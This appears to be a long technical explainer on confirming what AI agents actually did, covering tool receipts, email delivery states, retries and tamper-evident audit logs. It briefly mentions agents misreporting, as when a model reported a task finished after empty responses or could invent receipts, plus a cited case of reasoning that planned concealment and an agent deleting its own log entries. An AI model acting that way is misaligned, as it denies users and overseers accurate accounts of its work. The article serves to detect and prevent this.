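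Checking whether the evidence supports the claim is much harder. The simplest rule that Hu and colleagues tried accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the evidence. If the claim is "The supplier accepted the message" and the mail service's response is "Accepted for sending, message M-2291", the rule accepts the claim because two of its four distinct words, "accepted" and "message", appear in the response. But it was the mail service that accepted the message, and the supplier may never have seen it.

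On 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and evidence, this rule wrongly accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims. A stricter rule that also looks for contradictions and for conflicting names or numbers wrongly accepted 7.3%, but it rejected about 15% of the supported claims. The stricter rule's rate of wrong acceptances rose to 9.4% on kinds of error that Hu and colleagues had held back while tuning it. A language model acting as judge wrongly accepted 12.5% of the same material.

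These claims concerned the contents of documents, so the rates may not carry over to claims about sent emails. Hu and colleagues also assume that the program recording the run is trustworthy. Still, their results suggest that even if a developer makes the link between a claim and a receipt very hard to fake, the system will accept some claims that go beyond the evidence.

A runtime notice, such as a list of executed calls under each answer, avoids part of the problem because no program has to interpret a vague claim from the agent like "All taken care of".

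### ZeroClaw's receipts

ZeroClaw, a runtime for AI agents, offers a list of this kind. Its *Tool Receipts* credits Basu for the idea, but the implementation is simpler. At startup, ZeroClaw generates a 256-bit key and keeps it in memory, never on disk or in the model's input. After each tool call, it computes an HMAC over the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the time. It then adds the receipt, a string containing the time and the HMAC, to the tool result that the model reads. According to ZeroClaw, this takes less than a millisecond per call.

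Operators can switch receipts on or off, so anyone who relies on them should check the setting. A separate setting adds a list of receipts to the end of each reply. ZeroClaw's example configuration turns receipts on but leaves this list off. With the list off, the user may still see receipts in the model's own text, because the model can copy them from its input and ZeroClaw can instruct it to do so.

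A missing receipt exposes a fabrication only if someone notices that it is missing. ZeroClaw's documentation calls such a fabrication "visible", but its table of features lists no program that compares the model's prose with the receipts. A user who sees "I sent the email" with no list of receipts underneath has to know that there should have been one. In ZeroClaw's example, the list gives only the tool's name and the receipt string. The user can't verify the string without the key, and the model could type a similar list with an invented string.

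A valid receipt doesn't always mean that the tool ran, either, because ZeroClaw creates receipts for blocked calls as well as approved ones. If its approval rules had stopped the supplier email, it would still have created a valid receipt for send_email, and only the result would show that the email hadn't gone out.

ZeroClaw uses one key for every conversation and replaces it when the program restarts. A thief who copies the disk doesn't get the key. But if the operator restarts ZeroClaw before the supplier complains that no email arrived, nobody can verify the receipt, because the old key is gone. The project plans to store receipts in a database but doesn't plan to make them verifiable after a restart. The receipts can therefore expose a false report while the program is running, but they are poor evidence in a dispute after a restart.

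### Shared keys and public keys

Keeping the key for longer would not settle a dispute with the supplier, because anyone who can check a MAC can also create one. With the key, the company operating the agent could create a receipt today for an email its agent never sent.

Settling a dispute requires public-key signatures, which the supplier could check but not forge. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes Acta, a receipt format that uses such signatures. A program between the agent and its tools decides whether to allow each call and signs a record of the decision. For the supplier email, the record would contain the tool's name, the decision "allow", the time and the signer's identifier. It would omit the address and the text, because Acta excludes tool arguments for privacy. It could include a hash of the arguments, which would let someone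 who already has the email confirm that the record refers to it.

The supplier would have to get the public key from a source it trusts, such as the customer's verified website. Otherwise, a forger could sign a false receipt with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature would pass. Farley added a rule against accepting enclosed keys after a public test of an earlier version exposed this weakness.

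Even a genuine Acta decision receipt doesn't show that the agent sent the email. Farley states that "allow" records permission and that readers must not take it as evidence that the tool ran. To show that it ran, the signer has to issue another receipt after the call, and none of the draft's six receipt types is specifically for a completed tool call. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with a similar limit. It signs the request before the tool runs, so the signature shows only that the call was authorised.

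Like the ATTP draft, Acta is an individual's proposal, not an IETF standard. The August 2026 version is an independent submission for information only, and it expires on 2 March 2027 unless Farley renews or replaces it. The IETF's listing of the June version shows no route to publication. The format is also still changing. The August version corrects contradictory instructions about which part of a receipt to sign. A reviewer found the contradiction by building a separate program to check receipts. Programs that followed different instructions would have rejected each other's valid receipts.

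Public keys let more people check a receipt, but they don't guarantee that the signer is honest. If the customer's company runs the signing program, it can sign a false receipt as easily as a true one. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) raises this objection to Basu's receipts and to Acta, and proposes that the service receiving the call sign instead. Under Figuera's Sello protocol, the mail service would create the receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log.

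| | Basu and ZeroClaw | Acta | Sello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the receipt | Runtime | Program that approves tool calls | Mail service |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the public key | Anyone can check the signature, but only the owner can read the contents |
| Who could forge it | Anyone with the secret key | Holder of the private key | Mail service |
| What it shows about the supplier email | The runtime's record of the call and its result | Permission to call send_email | The mail service's record of the request and its outcome |

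An operator that controlled the entire runtime still couldn't forge a Sello receipt without the mail service's private key. The obstacle is that mail services would have to adopt the protocol, and they have little reason to. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Computing time is unlikely to be a barrier, since creating a receipt took about half a millisecond on Figuera's laptop. A mail service could also sign a false record, either by mistake or by colluding with the operator. Even an honest service can attest only to its own part in the events, which in this example was accepting the message for sending.

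## From tool call to delivered message: what the runtime can confirm

When the mail service returns "Accepted for sending", the supplier's mail server still has to receive the email, store it in a mailbox and show it to someone. People use "sent" for any of these stages, but no single component can confirm all of them.

| State of the supplier email | Who can confirm it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
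| Requested | Runtime | The model's tool call, call-71 |
| Executed | Runtime | Its record that send_email ran |
| Accepted by the mail service | Mail service | "Accepted for sending, message M-2291" |
| Accepted by the supplier's mail server | Both mail servers | Reply code 250 in the mail service's log |
| Delivered | Supplier's mail server | A delivery notification, if the sender asked for one |
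| Read | The supplier | A read notification or, better, a reply |

From its own records, the runtime can confirm only that a tool call was requested and executed. A signed receipt can then protect those records. To confirm later states, such as delivery, the runtime depends on other companies' systems, whose messages may arrive days after the agent has finished, or never.

### What an acceptance code commits a server to

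Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP; Klensin, 2008). The sending server transmits the email's text and marks the end with a line containing a single full stop. The receiving server then replies with a three-digit code, whose first digit shows which server is now responsible for the message.

| Code starts with | Responsible server | What that server does |
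|---|---|---|
| 2 (normally 250) | Supplier's | Delivers the message, retries if it can't, or notifies the sender of the failure |
| 4 (temporary refusal) | Mail service's | Tries again later or returns the message to the user |
| 5 (permanent refusal) | Mail service's | Should not try the same server again until the user has reviewed the problem |

So a 250 commits the server to deliver the message or report a failure, but it doesn't confirm delivery. The server may only be a relay with no direct access to the mailbox. If the server finds that it can deliver an email to only some of its recipients, Klensin still requires a positive reply, followed by a failure notice for the others. The server can therefore return a 250 for an email to the supplier's office and warehouse even if the warehouse gets nothing.

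A failure notice can also come too late to be useful, because servers generally keep retrying for at least four or five days before they give up. If the agent sends the email on 10 May while the supplier's server is down, the runtime gets "Accepted for sending" within a second, but the user may not hear about the failure until 14 or 15 May, when the delivery is due or already late. The notice goes by email to the message's return address, so the runtime will miss it unless something watches that mailbox and matches the notice to call-71.

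Because of spam, mail servers sometimes drop messages without telling the sender. Klensin calls this "extremely dangerous" and would limit it to messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate, but a filter can misjudge an ordinary email. If the server replies 250 and no failure notice arrives within a week, the message was probably delivered, but the runtime can't be certain.

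A successor to the IETF's 2008 standard, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, has since been approved as an Internet Standard and keeps text from the older document.

### Delivery and read notifications

A sender gets a failure notice by default, but the RFC 3461 extension lets the sending side request a delivery status notification on success, on failure, on both or on neither (Moore, 2003, *SMTP DSN Extension*). According to kilabit.info's *RFC 3461 3464 ESMTP DSN*, companion standards define the status codes (RFC 3463) and the container for the report (RFC 3464). A program can therefore read the result without interpreting a sentence.

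A success notification is the best technical evidence of delivery, but the sender can get one only if the servers involved support the extension. Klensin defines final delivery as the point when a message leaves the SMTP system, normally for the recipient's mailbox, although other software may still process it. An email in the supplier's spam folder could therefore count as delivered.

*Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the standard known as RFC 8098, defines read notifications, which the recipient's mail program can return after delivery. A notification can report that the program displayed the message, printed it or deleted it without displaying it, or that the recipient refuses to provide such reports. A missing notification is therefore almost no evidence of whether the supplier read the email. A notification that the message was displayed shows that the text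 appeared on a screen, but the supplier may not have noticed the date.

Read marks are even less informative when a program handles the incoming messages. In *The Message That Got Blue Ticks But Never Arrived*, Wu Long describes a fault in which WhatsApp marked a message as delivered and read although it never reached the OpenClaw agent. The post links the fault to reconnections and cites a report in OpenClaw's issue tracker. A supplier that uses an agent to handle its inbox could have the same problem.

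The simplest remedy is to end the email with "Please confirm the new date." A reply that mentions 14 May is better evidence than any automatic notification.

### When the request times out

Suppose that send_email sends a request to the mail service and receives no answer within 30 seconds, so the runtime stops waiting. The mail service may never have received the request, or it may have received it and refused it. It may also have accepted the email and sent an answer that never arrived, in which case the supplier could already have the email about 14 May.

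The runtime has the same evidence in all three cases, so the only accurate status is "unknown". "Failed" could be as wrong as "sent", and is an easier mistake to make because the tool returned an error.

Some errors are unambiguous. If the runtime couldn't open a connection, no email went out, so retrying is safe. OpenClaw relies on this for WhatsApp, where a send fails immediately if the account has no active connection.

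Mail servers have had the ambiguous version of this problem for decades. Partridge (1988), in *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, investigated why users of CSNET, an early computer network, kept receiving several copies of the same message. Many of the duplicates arose like this:

1. The sending server transmits the message and the final full stop.
2. The receiving server decides to accept the message and now has a copy to deliver.
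3. The connection breaks, or the sending server gives up waiting, before the 250 arrives.
4. The sending server has to assume that the message didn't arrive, so it sends it again.
5. The recipient gets two copies.

The wait for the 250 often lasted several minutes because receiving servers did a lot of work before replying, such as expanding a mailing list. Partridge thought these delays might be the second most common cause of duplicate messages on the internet, after messages that circulate in loops. He advised receiving servers to reply as soon as the message was safely on disk, and senders to wait at least five minutes. The 2008 standard sets the minimum wait at ten minutes.

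These measures make duplicates rarer but can't eliminate them, because the connection can always fail just before the last confirmation arrives. Eiloart (2008) posted a log entry in *duplicate messages* showing that the sending server wrote all 1,189 bytes of a message, timed out, and marked the message for another attempt. Eiloart suspected that the other site had accepted the message without sending its final confirmation.

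SMTP thus accepts some duplicates to avoid losing mail, which is sensible for most email. Whether an agent should do the same depends on what the message asks for. A supplier who reads twice that the delivery "has moved to 14 May" still has the right date, but a second copy of "please push the delivery back by a week" could delay it by another week. Similarly, if an agent retries a payment tool without checking whether the first call succeeded, it could pay the same invoice twice.

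### Retrying with an idempotency key

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. An idempotency key is an identifier that gives a request this property. For the supplier email, it would work as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates a unique key, such as k-3051, stores it and includes it in the request.
2. The mail service has no record of k-3051, so it accepts the email and stores the key together with its answer.
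3. The answer never reaches the runtime, which times out.
4. The runtime repeats the request with the same key.
5. The mail service finds k-3051 and returns the stored answer, "Accepted for sending, message M-2291", without sending another email.

If the first request had never arrived, the key would be new to the mail service at step 4, and the service would send the email then. In both cases the runtime gets an answer and the mail service sends one email. This works only if the mail service supports such keys, saves the key and the message together, and keeps the key until the retry arrives.

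If the runtime passes the timeout on to the model, the model may request send_email again. A runtime that creates one key per tool call would treat this as a new call, call-72, and give it a new key, so the supplier could get two emails. The developer could instead compute the key from the address and the text, but the key would change if the model reworded the email. Such a key could also block a message that the user wants to send twice, such as "Any news on the delivery?" It is safer for the runtime to handle retries itself and return "unknown" to the model if it has to give up.

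The key also protects only the step between the runtime and the mail service. The mail service can still send the supplier's server a duplicate, which only the receiving side can filter out. OpenClaw's *Messages* describes such a filter for incoming chat messages. Chat services can redeliver a message after a reconnection, so OpenClaw keeps a cache in memory to catch repeats. This kind of cache normally disappears when the program restarts, but for WhatsApp, OpenClaw also recognises completed messages after a restart.

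### Checking the effect instead of the call

If the mail service doesn't support idempotency keys, the runtime can check the account's sent folder. If it finds a message with the right address and text, it can change the status from "unknown" to "accepted by the mail service". Finding no message is weaker evidence, because the mail service may still be processing the request or may be slow to store the copy. The runtime should therefore wait and check again before retrying, though a small risk of a duplicate remains.

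tianpan.co's *Silent Success*, a practitioner's blog post from April 2026, recommends that tools that change something return a fixed set of fields, including a status and an error code, instead of a sentence. A program could then compare the result with the agent's claim more easily, but this is no help when the response never arrives or is wrong.

Comparing the system's state before and after the agent's run avoids relying on either the claim or the response. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark on this idea. Its 224 tasks use working copies of four office services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that calls these services, and each task needs between 1 and 24 calls, 5.3 on average. Scoring works in three steps:

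1. The test program saves the contents of the service's database before the run and again afterwards.
2. It lists every entry that the run added, deleted or changed.
3. It compares this list with the changes the task called for. Apart from fields such as timestamps, any change that the task doesn't explain makes the agent fail.

A similar test of the supplier email would fail an agent that informed the supplier but also emailed a competitor, because the test would not allow unexplained changes. A test that only looked for the right email would pass that agent.

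Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models. Without documentation for the services, DeepSeek-v3.2 fully passed the most tasks (76%) and Llama-4-Scout the fewest (29%). A second score gives partial credit for required changes, but no credit if the agent also made an unexplained change. On that score, DeepSeek-v3.2 got 88.1 out of 100 and Llama-4-Scout got 38.0. Giving agents the relevant documentation raised the average pass rate by 7 percentage points. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026.

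In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect research files in a hub, a feature that Box had opened to outside programs in July 2025. Without documentation, it tried a different feature, received empty responses and reported that it had finished. The comparison still failed the run because the required changes were missing from the database. With the documentation, the model created the hub and passed.

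In the benchmark, repeating the same call after an error also predicted a lower score for eight of the nine models, which is a reason for caution about retries. This is only a correlation, based on another model's labelling of the runs, and agents may repeat calls more often on tasks that are too hard for them.

State comparison can't confirm that an email reached its recipient. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copies because the agent can't see them, so an agent could pass a calendar task by creating a meeting even if no invitation reached anyone. The purpose of the supplier email is to reach the supplier. Comparing the user's mailbox before and after would show a copy in the sent folder, but the runtime can't check the supplier's mailbox.

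A before-and-after comparison also misses anything that the agent did and then undid, such as sending an email and deleting the sent copy. In a live account, unlike in a test environment, other people also make changes. If a colleague sent an email from the same account during the run, the comparison would list it among the agent's changes. The runtime could look only for messages carrying its own identifiers, but it would then miss unexpected ones.

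### Phantom delivery in OpenClaw

A message can also disappear before anything tries to transmit it. *Phantom Delivery*, a post on the blog where Wu Long's piece first appeared, describes two reports from OpenClaw's issue tracker. In one, #49225, an agent's emoji reactions reached a WhatsApp group but its text replies did not. The session's transcript still showed the replies as if they had arrived. According to the post, the transcript records a reply as soon as the model produces it, and delivery happens later, in a separate step. Reactions and texts also go through different code, so one can work while the other fails.

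In the other report, 49223, one agent asked a second agent to post "hello" in a WhatsApp group. The second agent took the request for routine coordination between agents and answered REPLY_SKIP, a code word that, like NO_REPLY, keeps a reply from going out. Nothing appeared in the group, and the first agent had no sign that anything had gone wrong. When the user's instruction explicitly ruled out the code words, the message went through, which is good evidence that the connection to WhatsApp worked. The first agent had correctly decided to post, but the code word stopped the message before it reached WhatsApp.

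The project's documentation confirms a closely related failure, though not these two reports. OpenClaw's *mention gating and history* describes a setting under which an agent's answer appears in a group chat only if the model calls a messaging tool. If the model only writes its answer, the answer stays private. People in the group see the typing indicator and then nothing, while the log reads "dispatch complete". The same log entry contains "replies=0", which is what a monitoring program should check.

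After this failure, OpenClaw now prompts the model once more to send the reply with the tool. If that also fails, it posts a short notice in the chat that it generated a reply but could not deliver it. It does not retry if the text is a short note, if its rules forbid sending, or if a reply has already gone out, to avoid a duplicate. The failure affects only operators who turned on the setting, which is off by default.

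The supplier email could disappear in the same way if the user's agent handed it to a second agent that manages the company's mail account. If the second agent replied with a code word, the first agent's records would show a completed handover even though no agent had called send_email. *Phantom Delivery* recommends logging every decision not to send, so that each suppressed message has its own entry.

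### Status words for the supplier email

The same post proposes marking each message in a transcript as produced, dispatched, confirmed or failed. This would be a clear improvement on a transcript with no delivery status, but "confirmed" means only that the provider acknowledged the message, and a user could easily take it to mean that the supplier has it. The four words also don't cover a timeout. A fuller set for the supplier email could look like this:

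| Status | When the runtime may use it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The model has output the tool call | "The agent has asked to email the supplier." |
| Not sent | The runtime blocked or suppressed the email, or the mail service refused it | "No email went out", with the reason |
| Unknown | The request went out and no answer came back | "The email may or may not have gone out." |
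| Accepted for sending | The mail service said so | "The mail service accepted the email at 10:42." |
| Accepted by the supplier's server | The mail service's log contains a 250 | "The supplier's mail server accepted the email." |
| Delivered | A success notification arrived | "The supplier's mail server reported delivery." |
| Delivery failed | A failure notification arrived | "A mail server reported that it could not deliver the email." |
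| Displayed | A read notification arrived | "The supplier's mail program reported displaying the email." |
| Answered | A reply arrived | "The supplier replied", with the reply |

Code should set the status from the runtime's records, and the model's final answer should not claim more than the current status supports. For many agents, the status will never get beyond "accepted for sending", because nothing in their runtime reads the mail service's log or the notifications. The status also needs a timestamp, since an email accepted at 10:42 can still come back as undeliverable four days later.

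Showing "unknown" gives the user a reason to phone the supplier if the delivery is close, which neither "sent" nor "failed" would do reliably. "Failed" might even lead her to send the email again herself. A developer may still be reluctant to show "unknown" because it looks like a defect in the product.

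## Audit trails that show when they have been altered

The status "accepted for sending" helps settle a dispute only if nobody has changed it since. Suppose the supplier complains on 20 May that it never heard about the new date. By then, the company that runs the agent or an employee who approved the wrong text might want to change the record. An audit trail should therefore let readers check whether anyone has altered it.

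### What one entry has to hold

An entry for the supplier email could look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 May, 10:42:07 | Did the email go out before the supplier loaded the goods? |
| Call identifier | call-71 | Which request by the model led to the email? |
| Tool and version | send_email 2.3 | Did this version have a known bug? |
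| Arguments as executed | orders@supplier.example, "Please note that the delivery has moved to 14 May." | What did the runtime submit for sending? |
| Authority | User u-88, through the company's orders mailbox | On whose behalf did the agent act, and with which account? |
| Approval | a-17, by u-88 at 10:41, for this address and text, used once | Did a person agree to this email? |
| Outcome | "Accepted for sending, message M-2291" | How did the mail service respond? |

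The audit trail has to record the executed arguments because software can change a value after the model has written it, as Gurram's experiment showed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records both versions, with one field for the action the model proposed and another for the action that ran. It also recommends that an approval carry a signature tying the approver to the specific action.

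The approval field also needs to record how many times the approval was used. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which the system acted on one approval several times after agents retried a step, delegated it or resumed after a crash. If the user approved one email to the supplier, an entry marked "used twice" would show that the second email had no approval of its own.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. This omission has a drawback, since in the Gemini case the written reasoning was the main evidence of a plan to conceal something.

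Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that agent logs rarely hold approvals and never hold timestamps. That finding comes only from three public collections of test runs, not from logs of agents in everyday use. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found explicit approvals in 8 of the 7,953 runs and timestamps in none. When a log doesn't record approvals, a rule that risky actions need prior approval flags every risky action. Rules of this kind fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs.

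In the largest collection, the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also checked τ-bench, a collection where the agent must get confirmation before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 τ-bench runs. So an approval field in the log doesn't help if the product has no step for the user to give approval.

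### Who writes the entries and who can change them

The runtime has to write the entries, since the model could skip one or get one wrong, as it could with notify_user.

The runtime also has to store log entries where the agent can't change them. Many agents can run shell commands with the permissions of an account on the machine. If that account can write to the log file, a single command can delete the entry for the supplier email. The model might issue that command by mistake while clearing disk space, or because it followed a malicious instruction on a web page. The agent's tools should therefore run under one account and the logging program under another, preferably on a different machine. The store should accept new entries but refuse changes and deletions.

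Shah and Kathrotia give another reason to store the log separately. When a runtime undoes a failed step, it may also delete that step from the session's history. A log kept in that history would lose the record of the failed step, which is the part an investigator most needs.

A separate store doesn't stop an agent from flooding the log with entries or acting through a route the runtime doesn't log. Shah and Kathrotia list both as open problems.

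### A chain of three entries

Permissions can fail, and an administrator can usually override them. A hash chain doesn't prevent changes to the log, but it makes many of them visible. The logging program stores a hash with each entry and computes it from the entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows a chain for the supplier email, with its entries split by event. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

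| i | Entry | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:50, user u-88 approved call-71 | H(h(0), entry 1) = 3f9c |
| 2 | 10:42:06, runtime ran call-71: send_email to orders@supplier.example, "Please note that the delivery has moved to 14 May." | H(3f9c, entry 2) = a07e |
| 3 | 10:42:07, mail service answered call-71: "Accepted for sending, message M-2291" | H(a07e, entry 3) = 5b12 |

Suppose someone changes "14 May" to "15 May" in entry 2. A checking program replays the chain:

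1. It computes H(h(0), entry 1) and gets 3f9c, which matches.
2. It computes H(3f9c, altered entry 2) and gets e4d8. The stored hash is a07e, so the program reports a break at entry 2.
3. If the forger has also replaced a07e with e4d8, entry 2 passes. The program then computes H(e4d8, entry 3) and gets 91c3 instead of 5b12, so the break moves to entry 3.

Deleting entry 2 also causes a break, because the program would then compute entry 3's hash from 3f9c instead of a07e. Swapping two entries has a similar effect.

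### What a valid chain can hide

The forger can then replace 5b12 with 91c3, and the whole chain will pass. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the store can do this. Bindschaedler and colleagues' program took about 48 microseconds to record an entry, including hashing. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. Suppose the mail service had rejected the email and entry 3 recorded the rejection. If the operator deleted entry 3, entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain. It would look as if the runtime had sent the request and never received an answer.

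The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a second email that the agent sent with a script instead of send_email. The entries before and after it would still link up correctly.

An entry can be false from the start, because of a bug or because an intruder controls the runtime. Like a signature, the chain protects a false entry from later changes just as it does a true one.

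### Publishing the latest hash

The operator can guard against later rewriting by giving the latest hash to someone outside its control. For example, the runtime could send 5b12 to an outside auditor every evening. If the operator later rewrote the chain or cut off its end, the auditor would see that the chain no longer led to 5b12. The auditor doesn't need access to the emails, and the hash reveals practically nothing about them. The operator can still change anything logged since the last hash went out, which is a reason to send hashes often.

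A published hash can also expose an operator that keeps two versions of the log. The operator might show the auditor a chain with "14 May" and the supplier one with "15 May", and both chains would be valid. Posting the hash publicly is better than emailing it, because the operator could email the auditor and the supplier different hashes, and they would find out only if they compared them.

### Forward integrity

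An intruder might break in between two publications. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee (1997) defined a property called forward integrity, which protects the entries written before the break-in. One way to get it is to combine MACs with a key that keeps changing:

1. The runtime starts with a secret key. An auditor keeps a copy on another machine.
2. During the first minute, the runtime adds a MAC computed with this key to every entry.
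3. At the end of the minute, it puts the key through a one-way function, uses the result as the new key and erases the old one.
4. It repeats this every minute.

An intruder who takes over the runtime at 11:00 finds only the 11:00 key. The function is one-way, so the intruder can't compute the 10:42 key or write a valid MAC for an altered supplier email. The auditor can derive every key from the first one and check every entry. The intruder could still delete entries from the end, but if the runtime logs at least one entry a minute, even when idle, the auditor would see a gap the intruder couldn't fill. A crash could leave the same gap.

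This works against an outsider but not against the operator, who could secretly keep the first key and forge everything. The intruder can also write whatever they like from 11:00 on. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own system.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a published hash with a plain chain, the supplier would need every entry from that one to the latest, and most of them would be about other companies. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove that the entry belongs to the log without showing the others.

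With four entries, the logging program hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together. The operator publishes this last hash, called the root. To prove that entry 2 is included, the operator gives the supplier the entry, the hash of entry 1, and the pair hash for entries 3 and 4. The supplier hashes entry 2, hashes the result together with the hash of entry 1, hashes that together with the pair hash for entries 3 and 4, and compares the outcome with the root.

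Proving that an entry is in a log of four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

| What someone does | Revealed by replaying the chain? | What else can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Alters an entry but not the later hashes | Yes | |
| Recalculates the whole chain | No | A published hash; forward integrity, for entries from before a break-in |
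| Cuts off the end | No | A hash published after the missing entries; a gap in regular entries |
| Shows two readers different versions | No | A published hash that both readers check |
| Acts without creating an entry | No | The mail service's own log |
| Writes a false entry | No | The mail service's own log |

No cryptographic technique in this table helps with the last two rows. Someone has to compare the audit trail with a record from outside the runtime, such as the mail account's log.

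Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that executes tool calls inside protected hardware, which can attest that the program is an unmodified, published version. This would make it harder to execute a tool call without logging it, but they haven't built it, and actions taken outside the protected program would still go unlogged.

### The cost of a tamper-evident log

Their prototype, the Agent Flight Recorder, combines most of these techniques. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from every batch of 100. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's hash, so that a missing batch would also show, and publishes the resulting 32-byte hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain.

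To test it, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions.

| Tampering | Chain alone | With Merkle trees | With Merkle trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapped entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

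The chain missed only the change to the last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. The Merkle tree caught the change because the program had stored the entry's hash when it closed the batch. A forger who could also rewrite the stored tree would escape detection, so the middle column assumes that the checker has an untouched copy. The results mainly confirm what the mathematics predicts.

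The measurements of overhead are more informative. On artificial workloads, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. In the same tests, preparing a publication took up to about 30 milliseconds, once per batch. These delays would not be noticeable next to a call to a mail service. On five real runs by a coding agent, with only 38 events in total, the extra time per entry was about 14 microseconds.

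Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing would cost $6,885 per 100,000 entries on the Ethereum blockchain itself and $2.30 on a network built on top of it, based on fees measured on a test network and assumed prices. At one entry per second, publishing every 100 entries would give the operator up to 100 seconds to alter an entry before its hash became public.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that two companies that have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a shared public log. A blockchain is worth using when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. They compared these options only in theory. The customer and the supplier already do business together, so they could probably agree on a timestamping service.

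Structured entries can also be easier to search, whether or not they are hashed. In a simulated incident, a text search for the safety check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. Searching the field for such checks returned only the relevant entry.

### Faults that a log of tool calls misses

A complete and untampered list of tool calls can still fail to explain a mistake. Suppose the user tells the agent early on to copy the warehouse on every email to the supplier. Later, the runtime summarizes the conversation to fit the model's input limit, and the summary omits this instruction. The agent then emails only the supplier. The entry for that email, call-71, would be correct in every field, but it wouldn't show why the agent left out the warehouse. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of users' constraints.

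The proposed remedy is to log every transfer of information as well as every action. The runtime writes a hash-chained record whenever it does one of eight things, such as reading a tool result, shortening the conversation, saving to memory or undoing a step. The record for a shortened conversation would list which instructions survived. Ordinary code can check whether an identifier is still there, but a model has to judge whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing.

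The test covered 240 runs. Half were harmless, and the other half each had one of six planted faults, such as a dropped constraint or an approval that the agent reused after the runtime had undone a step.

| Log | Faults detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 120) | Faulty step identified (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Standard monitoring data | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Transfer records, checks by code only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
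| Transfer records, all checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The gap is large partly because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records are designed to catch, while the other logs lacked the necessary fields. Although the test doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice, it does show which fields matter. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98% to 48%.

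Most records took between 12 and 22 microseconds to write, and records of a shortened conversation took 82. These figures exclude the checks that need a model, which would take far longer.

### Decisions from before the email

Some of the decisions behind the supplier email were made long before 10 May. Somebody chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and allowed it to send emails without anyone checking them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that covers this longer history, from the choice of a model through its training and deployment to later incidents.

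The design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of code in existing software report events such as a new model version or a changed instruction. The second stores these events in a hash chain, and the third lets auditors search and verify them. Human decisions have their own three types of entry: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements, such as a statement that a dataset's licence permits its use. Each entry records who made the decision, the reason and the scope.

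Suppose a manager had approved the agent only for emails within the company. The entry for call-71 would show a user's approval and look fine, but the longer trail would show that nobody had cleared the agent to write to suppliers. Both records are needed, because the standard fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose identify models, datasets and deployments but not tool calls, so the identifier call-71 would have to go into a free-text field.

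Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design works. They describe its overhead as modest, which is plausible, but they report no measurements of speed, storage or detection. They also say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has cut the trail short. However, replaying can't detect entries cut from the end, like the missing third entry in the example, unless the auditor knows from another source what the last hash should be.

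### Joining the logs of the chat, runtime, tool and mail service

The supplier email leaves traces in four logs, which different teams or companies usually design. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (2026) describes the resulting problem with a similar example, a report that an agent emails to a finance chief. For the supplier email, the logs could look like this:

| Log | Its own identifier | What it contains |
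|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Turn t-12 | The user's request and the final answer |
| Runtime | call-71 | The tool call and its result |
| Email tool | Request rq-905 | The request to the mail service and a status code |
| Mail service | M-2291 | The recipient, the message and the time |

If the logs share no identifiers, an investigator has to match entries by user and approximate time. The logs' clocks may differ by several hundred milliseconds, so if the agent emailed two suppliers within a second, the investigator could easily match a response to the wrong email and never notice.

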